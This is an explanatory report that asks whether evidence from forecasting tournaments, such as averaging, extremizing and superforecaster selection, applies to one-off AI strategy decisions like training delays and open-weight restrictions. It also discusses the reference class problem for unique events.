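# Does evidence from forecasting tournaments apply to one-off AI strategy decisions?

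## The inference from forecasting tournaments to AI strategy

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same future events, and an organizer scores them once the outcomes are known. The average of all the forecasts usually scores better than most of the forecasters. Some people conclude from this that a laboratory, government or funder making choices about artificial intelligence should average several perspectives on what to do, rather than act on whichever single argument looks best. In this report, "transfer" means the inference that a method shown to work on tournament questions also works on AI strategy decisions.

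At least one funder already relies on this inference. Macroscopic Ventures asked a panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre how likely deliberate slowing, by law or by choice, is to delay the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Oscar published the panel's pooled estimate of 19% for a delay of a year or more in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, written for the funder in December 2026. Oscar advises against deferring fully to the panel but calls its forecast "one important input", since generalist forecasters tend to do well on near-term predictions. This question is harder to settle than a near-term one because checking whether slowing caused a year's delay requires knowing when the AI would have arrived without it.

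### How a tournament question works

Tournament organizers write questions whose answers anyone can check later, such as "Will Norway's central bank raise its policy rate before 1 July?" Each question specifies an event, a deadline and usually a source for settling disputes. A question resolves when the outcome becomes clear and the organizer can score the forecasts. The time between a forecast and its resolution is the time horizon, which is weeks or months in most tournaments. Organizers ask dozens or hundreds of questions because a forecaster can get a single one right by luck.

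The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each. (Some tournaments also add the squared gap for the "no" side, which doubles every score.) Aggregation means combining several forecasts into one. If three people put the chance of the Norwegian rate rise at 90%, 60% and 30%, the plain mean is 60%.

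| Forecast | Score if the rate rises | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Score of the mean forecast (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The mean forecast scores 0.06 better than the three forecasters' average score, whichever way the question resolves. One forecaster does better than the mean forecast under each outcome, but it is a different person each time, and nobody knows who it will be before the bank meets.

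### What an AI strategy decision is

An AI strategy decision is a high-stakes choice about how to develop or govern AI that a laboratory, government or funder makes once or a few times. Delaying a training run is one example. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay will run past January if safety progress by then falls short, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the purpose as improving the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model. No incident had forced the decision. OpenAI also paused training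 earlier in the year, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a model built at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research other than pretraining continues during the delay. Amodei and Lifland disagree even more about strategy. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for a deal with China, while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier,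 Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

Restricting open models is another type of AI strategy decision. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download and alter the model. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer then loses control of it. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026) describes its 12 recommendations in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. They include barring those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. Hedlin (2026) emphasizes the American alternative, arguing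 in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should make safer open models a national priority or it will cede the field to China.

The remaining type of strategy decision is whether to fund a line of safety research. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits per grant for safety work on open-weight models. Among other directions, it proposes training that improves a model's defensive cyber skills more than its offensive ones. A single grant of that size matters little, so the strategic choice is which line of research a laboratory or foundation funds at all.

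Such decisions differ from tournament questions in three ways. The first is that each decision is singular. If Anthropic delays another run, it will do so with a different model, against different rivals and perhaps under different law. People still look for precedents. The chairmen of the two House committees compare Chinese AI models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment and DJI drones. In those cases the government was slow to act on early warnings, and Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove the network equipment. But these are only a few cases, and the chairmen themselves point out that nobody can unbolt a downloaded and renamed model as they would a radio on a cell tower.

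AI strategy decisions also resolve slowly or never, though parts of them resolve on time. Anyone will be able to see whether Anthropic starts pretraining in January, and that could be a tournament question. But nobody will be able to observe whether the delay lowered the risk of a catastrophe, because that depends on a comparison with a world in which Anthropic started in November. Lifland's figure of two to three days is also a difference between two such worlds, only one of which will exist.

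The last feature is sign reversal, in which a new fact or argument can turn an action from helpful to harmful in expectation, or the reverse. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that building too fast is reckless, but that not building may leave AI to authoritarian powers. The research grants carry the same risk on a smaller scale. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that the skill used to find and patch flaws can also help an attacker exploit unpatched systems.

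### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

The advice to average perspectives within a single decision predates these disputes. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the best-known statement of it there in 2014, in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. A sequence thinker uses one model of the world, breaking a decision into key questions, making a best guess on each, and accepting whatever follows. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several perspectives, notes which action each one favors, and weighs these conclusions against one another, limiting how much any very uncertain perspective can count.

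Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does basic research toward space colonization. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates to account for doubt. Two cuts of 50% leave a quarter of the vaccine charity's estimate. Cuts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% leave one part in 8,000 of the space charity's. The space charity still comes out ahead in the example because its original estimate is more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, and guesses about the value of settling space can easily be that large.

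A cluster thinker can do the same calculations but weights the results by how robust they are, meaning roughly how well they would hold up if one learned more. The space estimate becomes one weak consideration. The quality of the organization, expert opinion and the track record of similar charities are firmer considerations and all favor vaccines, so the cluster thinker chooses vaccines. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising.

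This claim is about choosing among existing options. Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for producing new ideas and for laying out assumptions so that others can challenge them, and he believes the world has too little of it.

Most of his reasons for trusting cluster thinking with the final choice don't depend on forecasting data, so they would hold even if that data didn't apply to AI strategy at all. One is that a long chain of reasoning fails if a single step is badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, multiplies the probabilities of ten propositions, each of which Hanson puts at 50% to 80%. If one of them deserved a probability of 1 in 100,000, the result would be far too high. Another reason is that a drunk person who finds a clever argument for jumping from a height should distrust it even without finding the flaw.

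Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking resembles the methods that forecast well in practice. He argues that successful systems in finance, software and political forecasting combine several models and deliberately keep any one of them from dominating. In support, he quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver on the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert political judgment. Silver writes that "aggregate or group forecasts are more accurate than individual ones", and that good individual forecasters do something similar on their own. Tetlock calls these forecasters foxes, people who draw on many ideas, as opposed to hedgehogs, who hold to one big idea. Foxes keep questioning their own views, much as a group of different people would.

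That passage replaces a crowd of people with a set of perspectives in one person's head, and an average of probabilities with a weighing of verdicts about what to do. Karnofsky acknowledges the second change, saying that he is after better decisions and not "correct beliefs". But a tournament scores only stated beliefs, and a donor who picks the vaccine charity need never settle on a probability that humans will colonize space.

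Commenters on the post objected to both substitutions. Michael Miller argued that a person who consults several perspectives has only their own beliefs about those perspectives, which may be inaccurate. Robert Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinking improves the median outcome, or accuracy on yes-or-no predictions, but that its rare failures come where the most is at stake, so results could get worse on average. Karnofsky disagreed, replying that his examples were meant to show sequence thinking producing clearly irrational behavior, which is worse than being wrong most of the time. Wiblin and Karnofsky both argued from thought experiments, and Brier scores would not have settled their disagreement, because a miss on a trivial question counts as much as a miss on a war.

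### The premises

Applied to a decision such as Anthropic's delay, the inference runs as follows.

1. Averaging cuts error. A combined forecast comes closer to the outcome than a typical one of the forecasts that went into it.
2. The event has a usable probability. The decision turns on some event, such as a catastrophe that six more weeks of security work would have prevented, and evidence can support one probability for it over another.
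3. Skill survives the horizon. People who forecast well over a few months also forecast better than others over the years or decades that the decision concerns.
4. Skill can be identified. Someone can tell whose judgment deserves weight on this question, even though nobody has yet scored a forecast on it or on anything much like it.
5. Errors are not shared. The forecasters, or the perspectives in one person's head, go wrong in different directions, so that their mistakes offset one another when combined.
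6. Better probabilities give better choices. A decision maker with more accurate forecasts picks actions that turn out better, including where a small change in the forecast would reverse the sign of the action.

Therefore someone choosing an AI strategy does better to average perspectives than to follow one of them.

Not everyone who makes the inference needs all six. Someone who simply averages everyone's forecasts can drop the fourth, which matters only to those who select a panel, as Macroscopic Ventures did, or give some forecasters more weight than others. The third and fifth can hold to varying degrees. If the three forecasters of the Norwegian rate rise had all relied on the same mistaken news report, their mean would include the full error from that report, but their other differences would still partly cancel. The sixth has no counterpart in a tournament, where the organizer scores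 the forecasts and nobody has to act on them.

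## Why averaging forecasts reduces error, and what the tournaments measured

The claim that averaging forecasts reduces error rests partly on arithmetic and partly on measurement. The arithmetic holds even for a question asked only once, so it applies to AI strategy decisions as well as central bank meetings. The measurements come mostly from one large tournament. They show how much a plain average reduced error on real questions, and the additional gains from more elaborate methods.

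### The arithmetic of an average

Let *p*₁ to *p*ₙ be the forecasts on a question, *m* their plain mean, and *o* the outcome, 1 or 0. Then

mean of (*p*ᵢ − *o*)² = (*m* − *o*)² + mean of (*p*ᵢ − *m*)²

The left side is the forecasters' average Brier score. The first term on the right is the Brier score of the mean forecast, and the second is the variance of the forecasts, a measure of their spread. The equation follows from writing each error *p*ᵢ − *o* as (*p*ᵢ − *m*) + (*m* − *o*), squaring it, and averaging over the forecasters. The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Since a variance cannot be negative, the mean forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and it scores better whenever any two of them disagree.

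Suppose three people put the chance of an event at 10%, 30% and 80%. Their mean is 40%. The squared deviations from it are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.16, which average 0.087.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Brier scores | 0.81, 0.49, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.09, 0.64 |
| Their average | 0.447 | 0.247 |
| Score of the mean forecast | 0.360 | 0.160 |
| Gain from averaging | 0.087 | 0.087 |

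The variance depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can calculate the gain from averaging once the forecasts are in. If a funder asks ten people how likely a six-week delay is to prevent a catastrophe, the mean of their answers will be at least as accurate as the individual answers are on average, even if nobody ever learns what the delay did.

But the gain is the same size whether the forecasts are close to the truth or far from it. If the three people had said 85%, 90% and 95% and the event did not happen, the mean forecast would get a poor score of 0.81, less than 0.002 better than the average of their individual scores. Even in the table, the mean forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens, which is worse than the 0.25 a person gets by always answering 50%.

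As with the Norwegian rate rise, one member of the group still beats the mean forecast whichever way the event goes. So the guarantee is most useful to someone who would otherwise pick an adviser at random. Someone with good reason to think one adviser knows more should give that adviser more weight.

Under the log score, the mean forecast is still guaranteed to do at least as well as the forecasters do on average, but the size of the gain depends on the outcome. In the example, using natural logarithms, the gain is 0.33 if the event happens and 0.18 if it does not. The median, which many forecasting platforms report instead of the mean, has no such guarantee. The median of the three forecasts is 30%, which has a squared error of 0.49 if the event happens, worse than the forecasters' average of 0.447. Medians can still do better than means over many questions, but showing that requires data.

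### How the tournament worked

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project won. Its researchers included Tetlock and another psychologist, Barbara Mellers.

*Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tournament ran for four seasons of about nine months each, with 85, 114, 147 and 136 resolved questions. The median question stayed open for 82 days. Most forecasts were for one to six months ahead, so Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, thinks they reveal little about forecasts of ten years or more.

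*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two seasons. The project began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and started its second season with 1,648. The researchers paid them a fixed sum regardless of accuracy, but leaderboards displayed the best scores. A companion study, *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), uses more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made in those two seasons.

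One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Another, from September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months, which it did not. Forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked until a question closed, and the project averaged their scores over the days the question was open.

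The researchers assigned most participants to their conditions at random, so differences in accuracy between the groups reflect the methods rather than the people using them. Some people worked alone, others worked in teams, and a third group traded on a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price serves as a forecast. The researchers also gave some participants a short course in probability.

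The project used the doubled Brier scale, on which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Its scores below are on that scale unless otherwise noted.

### Gains that need no track record

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, measured the effect of plain averaging. They took yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, from all four seasons, and used forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. They then used a statistical model to divide each method's effect among noise, bias (a systematic lean in one direction) and information.

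Averaging the forecasts of untrained people who worked alone improved the expected Brier score by a net 0.05. Lower noise improved it by 0.07, while greater bias and lost information worsened it by 0.02. These figures are on the ordinary scale; on the project's scale, the net gain is about 0.10. By the equation above, we would expect a gain of 0.05 if the forecasts had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, which is a lot of disagreement about an event only a month away.

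The first few people provide most of this gain. For *n* forecasters drawn at random from a large pool, the expected gain from averaging is the pool's variance multiplied by (1 − 1/*n*). Five people therefore provide 80% of the gain expected from an unlimited crowd. Satopää and colleagues found much the same in the data: enlarging a crowd of untrained people from 5 to 75 helped only a little, and did not correct the average's tendency to be too close to 50%. A laboratory that can find only six people competent to judge a training delay loses little of the noise reduction.

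Teams can also start without a record of past accuracy. In the second season, untrained people working alone averaged 0.39 on forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life, while untrained people in teams averaged 0.32. Team members shared news articles, explained their reasoning and criticized one another's. Mellers and colleagues had used teams to test the view that forecasters should work apart to keep their errors independent, and the results were strong evidence against it.

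The gains from averaging and from teamwork partly overlap, because people who talk to each other produce less noisy forecasts, which leaves less noise for averaging to remove. The team result also depends on training and feedback as well as discussion. The project taught its teams how to challenge a forecast constructively and showed them their scores as questions resolved. Advisers on an AI strategy decision can copy the discussion and the training, but they will see few scores.

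### Gains fitted to resolved questions

Some methods are more accurate than the plain average on short-range questions. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of directly stated forecasts. Team forecasts became more accurate than market prices when the researchers favored recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and recalibrated the result.

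The recalibration was mostly extremizing, which means pushing an average away from 50%, toward 0 or 1. The project's formula turns a mean forecast *m* into

*q* = *m*ᵃ / (*m*ᵃ + (1 − *m*)ᵃ)

where any *a* above 1 makes the forecast more extreme. At *a* = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, and one of 40% becomes 35%. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, developed a close relative that also has a single adjustable number, using forecasts from more than 1,300 experts.

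In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why moving an averaged forecast closer to 0% or 100% should help. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 95%, random error can pull people's answers down much further than up, so the average comes out too low. Second, each forecaster is cautious because they have only part of the evidence, but the group's combined evidence justifies more confidence.

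How far to push an average forecast toward 0% or 100% depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value. Two experts have each seen one flip come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. Their combined forecast should be two-thirds if they saw the same flip, but three-quarters if they saw different flips. The experts give the same probabilities in both cases, so nobody can work out the correct adjustment from those probabilities alone.

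Before each season, the project's researchers used past results to choose the settings that would have done best in all the earlier seasons. For the fourth season, they used an *a* of 1.5 for ordinary teams, and gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one. For superforecasters, they used a lower *a* of 1.32. The lower value fits the finding in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) that the average of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because its members already agree closely and are probably near the best forecast available.

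Atanasov and colleagues compared the results on the 136 questions of the fourth season:

| | Plain average | Average with fitted weights, recency and extremizing |
|---|---|---|
| 430 ordinary team forecasters | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| 139 superforecasters | 0.166 | 0.156 |

All the fitted adjustments together improved the ordinary forecasters' average by 0.025, while switching to a plain average of superforecasters' forecasts improved it by 0.062. The researchers also drew ten pairs of superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people in each pair, and every pair's plain average beat the fully adjusted forecast of all 430 ordinary forecasters.

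Extremizing by itself improved accuracy modestly. In a separate market where only superforecasters traded, the unadjusted prices scored 0.173. Extremizing them with an *a* of 1.32, the value that had worked best on the previous season's market, improved the score to 0.161. The best value in hindsight, 1.75, would have given 0.158.

The gain from selection is large, but it came from more than picking talented people. After the first season, the project put its 60 best performers, the top 2%, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. They averaged 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Frequent updating improves a score averaged over the life of a question, but it would not help someone who has to decide on a particular day. But superforecasters were already ahead in the first week of a question, when their scores averaged 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people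 working alone (lower is better).

Luck does not explain the superforecasters' accuracy. A group chosen for good luck should fall back toward the average in the next season, but Mellers et al. (2015) found in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that the superforecasters did not, two years in a row. Ordinary forecasters' ranks were less stable, with a correlation of 0.38 between one season and the next, so even dozens of scored answers from one season give only a rough guide to who will do well later.

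A better record also does little to guarantee accuracy on any one question. In September 2011 the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer, which made the answer yes. Trained teams, normally among the more accurate groups, scored an average of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 average for untrained people working alone.

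Someone deciding on a training delay has no earlier seasons of forecasts about training delays from which to estimate weights or a value of *a*. They could borrow the tournament's value, but this assumes that their advisers share about as much evidence as the people who forecast Serbia's candidacy did. They could also hire superforecasters, much as Macroscopic Ventures did when it turned to the Swift Centre, but this assumes that skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to their decision. Either assumption may be right, but the arithmetic of averaging doesn't establish either of them.

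Some methods adjust a single set of forecasts without past results, but they require other assumptions. Satopää and colleagues tested one that uses the spread of the forecasts to estimate how much of the disagreement is noise and how much reflects private knowledge. It then usually moves the average away from the forecasters' common starting point, which the researchers set at 50%. Overall, it improved accuracy more than any kind of averaging did. When nearly everyone in the crowd belonged to the same team, however, it did worse than one of the simpler averages because it treated some of the noise in their forecasts as private knowledge.

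For rare events, the result of extremizing depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose advisers put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 10% on average, and someone extremizes with *a* = 1.5. Pushing away from 50% gives about 4%. But if the advisers all began at 1% and each found separate evidence that raised their estimate, the average should be pushed up, away from 1%, and the same setting gives about 27%. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* warns that when an average falls on the wrong side of 50%, ordinary extremizing can move it further from the truth. It proposes estimating the starting point from what forecasters believe about one another's forecasts, information that a panel on AI strategy could at least supply.

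Bias is harder to deal with because averaging doesn't remove a bias that forecasters share. Detecting it requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, so nobody can estimate it from one set of forecasts on one question.

### AI forecasters and their ensembles

AI systems have now entered the same kind of contest, and their designers rely heavily on averaging. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. Several copies of a language model search the news independently, and each produces a probability. Another copy finds where they disagree and searches further to settle the facts. A final step extremizes the result, moving it away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge.

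The researchers tested the system on ForecastBench, a public set of questions about economics, politics, technology and sports. One question asked whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025. On the ordinary Brier scale, the system scored 0.1076 on one set of 498 questions, and the median forecast of a superforecaster panel scored 0.1110. The difference was not statistically significant. On a harder set of questions about politics, economics and AI, taken from busy prediction markets, the system scored 0.1258 and the market price scored 0.1106. Combining the system's forecasts with the market price gave better forecasts than either alone.

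These events had already happened, so the researchers had to keep the system from finding the answers. They estimate that about 1.65% of search results still leaked later information.

Alur and colleagues also compared ways of combining forecasts and found that a plain mean of repeated runs was hard to beat. When they asked a language model to read all the runs, judge them and give its own estimate, the result was much less accurate than the mean because the model put too much weight on outlying opinions. The extra searches worked better because they added new facts. With human forecasts, the median outperformed the mean, although it has no guarantee on any single question. For a panel of the general public, the median scored 0.145 and the mean 0.159 (lower is better). For superforecasters, the two were nearly equal.

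A live tournament avoids the problem of leaked answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran one from January to April 2026 and reported the outcome in *FutureEval Spring Results*. The tournament scored 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, on 297 questions. Outside developers ran 111 of the bots, and Metaculus ran the rest. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. All the questions were due to resolve between January and May. They covered, for example, how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, what gasoline would cost in April, and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Another was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May, which resolved yes. That question is close to the subject matter of AI strategy, but it tests only whether forecasters can predict what a government will have done by a given date, not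 whether they can predict if the action makes anyone safer.

Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's. The bot team averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). On yes-or-no questions, a score of that size means giving the true outcome about 1% less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03, or about 18% less. Nine of the ten professionals still finished individually ahead of every bot. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments.

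Much of the bot team's strength came from selection. Metaculus chose its members by their scores on roughly 200 other questions from the same tournament, so this method also needs resolved questions. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Beyond ten, scores fell as weaker bots joined, then leveled off at around 50 bots. This is consistent with the arithmetic, which compares a group's average forecast only with the forecasts of its own members. Adding weak forecasters can lower the average quality of a group by more than the extra spread offsets, and the weak ones are hard to identify without scores from earlier questions.

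## Whether a unique event has a probability or a reference class

The second premise of the inference from tournaments is that evidence can favor one estimate of an event's probability over another. If it can't, a funder who averages ten advisers' estimates of the chance that a six-week delay will prevent a catastrophe gets a number that isn't worth having. Some mathematicians have denied that a single event has a probability at all. More commonly, people doubt that anyone can find the right probability for an event unlike any before it.

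### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The Austrian mathematician Richard von Mises, writing in the 1920s, defined probability as a frequency in a long series of similar events. The share of cases with a given outcome has to settle toward a limit as the series grows, and picking out cases by a rule that ignores their outcomes must not change that limit. In his life insurance example, about 1.1% of men insured at the age of 40 died within a year. For von Mises, this figure describes the whole class of men, and it is meaningless to speak of one man's "probability of death", however much a doctor knows about his health. By the same standard, it was meaningless in September 2011 to speak of the probability that Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months.

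Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, independently developed the main alternative in the 1920s and 1930s. They treated a probability as a person's degree of belief and measured it by the bets the person would accept. Someone who gives the Norwegian rate rise a 60% chance regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the rate rises. A person can price such a ticket even if the event doesn't belong to a series.

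These prices must be coherent, which means that no combination of bets at those prices can guarantee a loss. Suppose the same person also regards 50 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if the rate does not rise. Someone can then sell this person both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the buyer loses 10 cents whatever the bank decides. De Finetti showed that incoherence also reduces accuracy under the squared error that tournaments use. Forecasts of 60% for a rise and 50% for no rise have a combined squared error of 0.41 if the rate rises and 0.61 if it does not. Cutting each forecast by five points lowers the error to 0.405 if the rate rises and 0.605 if it does not.

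Coherence requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but it barely restricts any single one. Two advisers can both be coherent even if one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90% and the other at one in a million. Ramsey and de Finetti allow each adviser to have a probability for the catastrophe, but the funder still needs a reason to prefer one adviser's number to another's.

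### The reference class problem

Forecasters usually justify a probability with a base rate, the frequency of the outcome in a reference class of similar past cases. But every event belongs to many classes. In the autumn of 2011, a forecaster asking whether Berlusconi would leave office before the new year could have used at least three. Italy had gone through about 60 governments in 65 years, so one might easily fall within a few months. Berlusconi had survived dozens of confidence votes, which suggested that he would stay. The prime ministers of Ireland and Portugal had both lost office that year during debt crises like Italy's, which suggested that he would go. Berlusconi resigned in November, but this doesn't prove that any one class was right, because each was compatible with either outcome.

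The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That works when one class is part of another, as 40-year-old smokers are part of all 40-year-olds. But Italian governments and leaders in debt crises overlap without either containing the other. Narrowing further doesn't help, because the narrowest class contains only Berlusconi in autumn 2011, and the frequency in a class of one is either 0% or 100%.

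Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability, so we can't avoid it by treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies. In one older account, we divide the possibilities into equally likely cases, but the answer depends on how we divide them. In another, probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, but somebody has to decide which features define the set-up.

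People who treat probabilities as degrees of belief need no reference class if they require only coherence, but then they can't explain why these probabilities should guide anyone's actions. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories". If they add a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies, which brings back the reference class problem. Hájek's own remedy is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The probability that a prime minister falls given that the country is Italy can then differ from the probability given that it is in a debt crisis, without the two conflicting. But someone who has to act still has to choose which one to use.

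Doctors face the same difficulty with individual patients. The philosopher Jonathan Fuller proposed that they should interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about the particular patient. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that the hard part is deciding which objective facts should constrain those beliefs, and that this raises the reference class problem again.

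### The case against probabilities of AI extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the limits of prediction at Princeton, applied this kind of doubt to AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They start from political legitimacy, arguing that a government that restricts open models because of a forecast owes an explanation, especially to the people and companies that would lose by it, while someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby does not. They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic, and that all of them fail for human extinction caused by AI.

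The most common way to estimate a probability is induction from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the answer by 20%, which is tolerable. The choice matters more for geopolitical events. For AI extinction, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. They accept that the difference between insurance and AI extinction is one of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class.

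A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory of how the event comes about. Narayanan and Kapoor give asteroid impacts as an example of an extinction risk for which this works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can use nuclear test data and some physics to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory, because the unknowns concern technology and government rather than a purely physical system. Some researchers estimate how much computation advanced AI will need by assuming that it matches the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far less reliable than the asteroid model, and even a good estimate of computing needs would not show whether people could control the resulting AI.

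The remaining basis for a probability is subjective judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it isn't an independent source of evidence, since a forecaster's intuition must itself rest on past cases or on some theory. Relying on judgment only excuses the forecaster from saying which. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons forecasters gave in the most thorough exercise on the subject, they found speculation that anyone might produce and estimates that differed by orders of magnitude. A good quantitative model wouldn't settle the matter either, because forecasters must allow for the chance that the model is wrong, and they can't get that chance from the model itself. A track record might persuade a skeptic even if an explanation can't, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure skill at forecasting events this rare.

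They don't object to single-case probabilities in principle. They call their argument empirical, say that better evidence could in theory change the conclusion, and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their objection would therefore apply to a government restricting open models, but not to Anthropic deciding whether to delay a training run. This exemption covers only the part of the argument about legitimacy, because a probability with no basis in past cases or theory is just as unreliable for a laboratory as for a government.

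Narayanan and Kapoor have trouble keeping to their own standard when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers reasonably asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Saying that a policy raises the chance of an unprecedented event means comparing two probabilities of that event, and neither is supported by a reference class or a theory.

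### Tournament questions were singular too

Uniqueness alone does not rule out useful probabilities, because forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were more accurate than people who always answered 50% on questions about one-off events, such as Serbia's application for EU candidate status and the possible fall of Berlusconi's last government. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) name John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the skeptics about unique events. They also note the opposing view that all events are unique in some way, so everything depends on how one defines the reference class.

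In a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, Tetlock uses the example of Greece's possible exit from the euro. He grants that it may have looked unprecedented in 2015, since no country had ever left the euro, but says a forecaster could also treat it as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. He says much the same of the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even these events are far less unusual than extinction from AI.

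The Greek example doesn't solve the reference class problem, because Tetlock's classes would presumably give different base rates. The tournament forecasters didn't solve it either, but their scores showed that their mixture of base rates and judgment worked on average over hundreds of questions. The project's short training course encouraged the use of reference classes, and Mellers and colleagues count the training among the causes of their group's accuracy. But the course also taught people to correct biases and average several estimates, so its success doesn't show how much reference classes helped.

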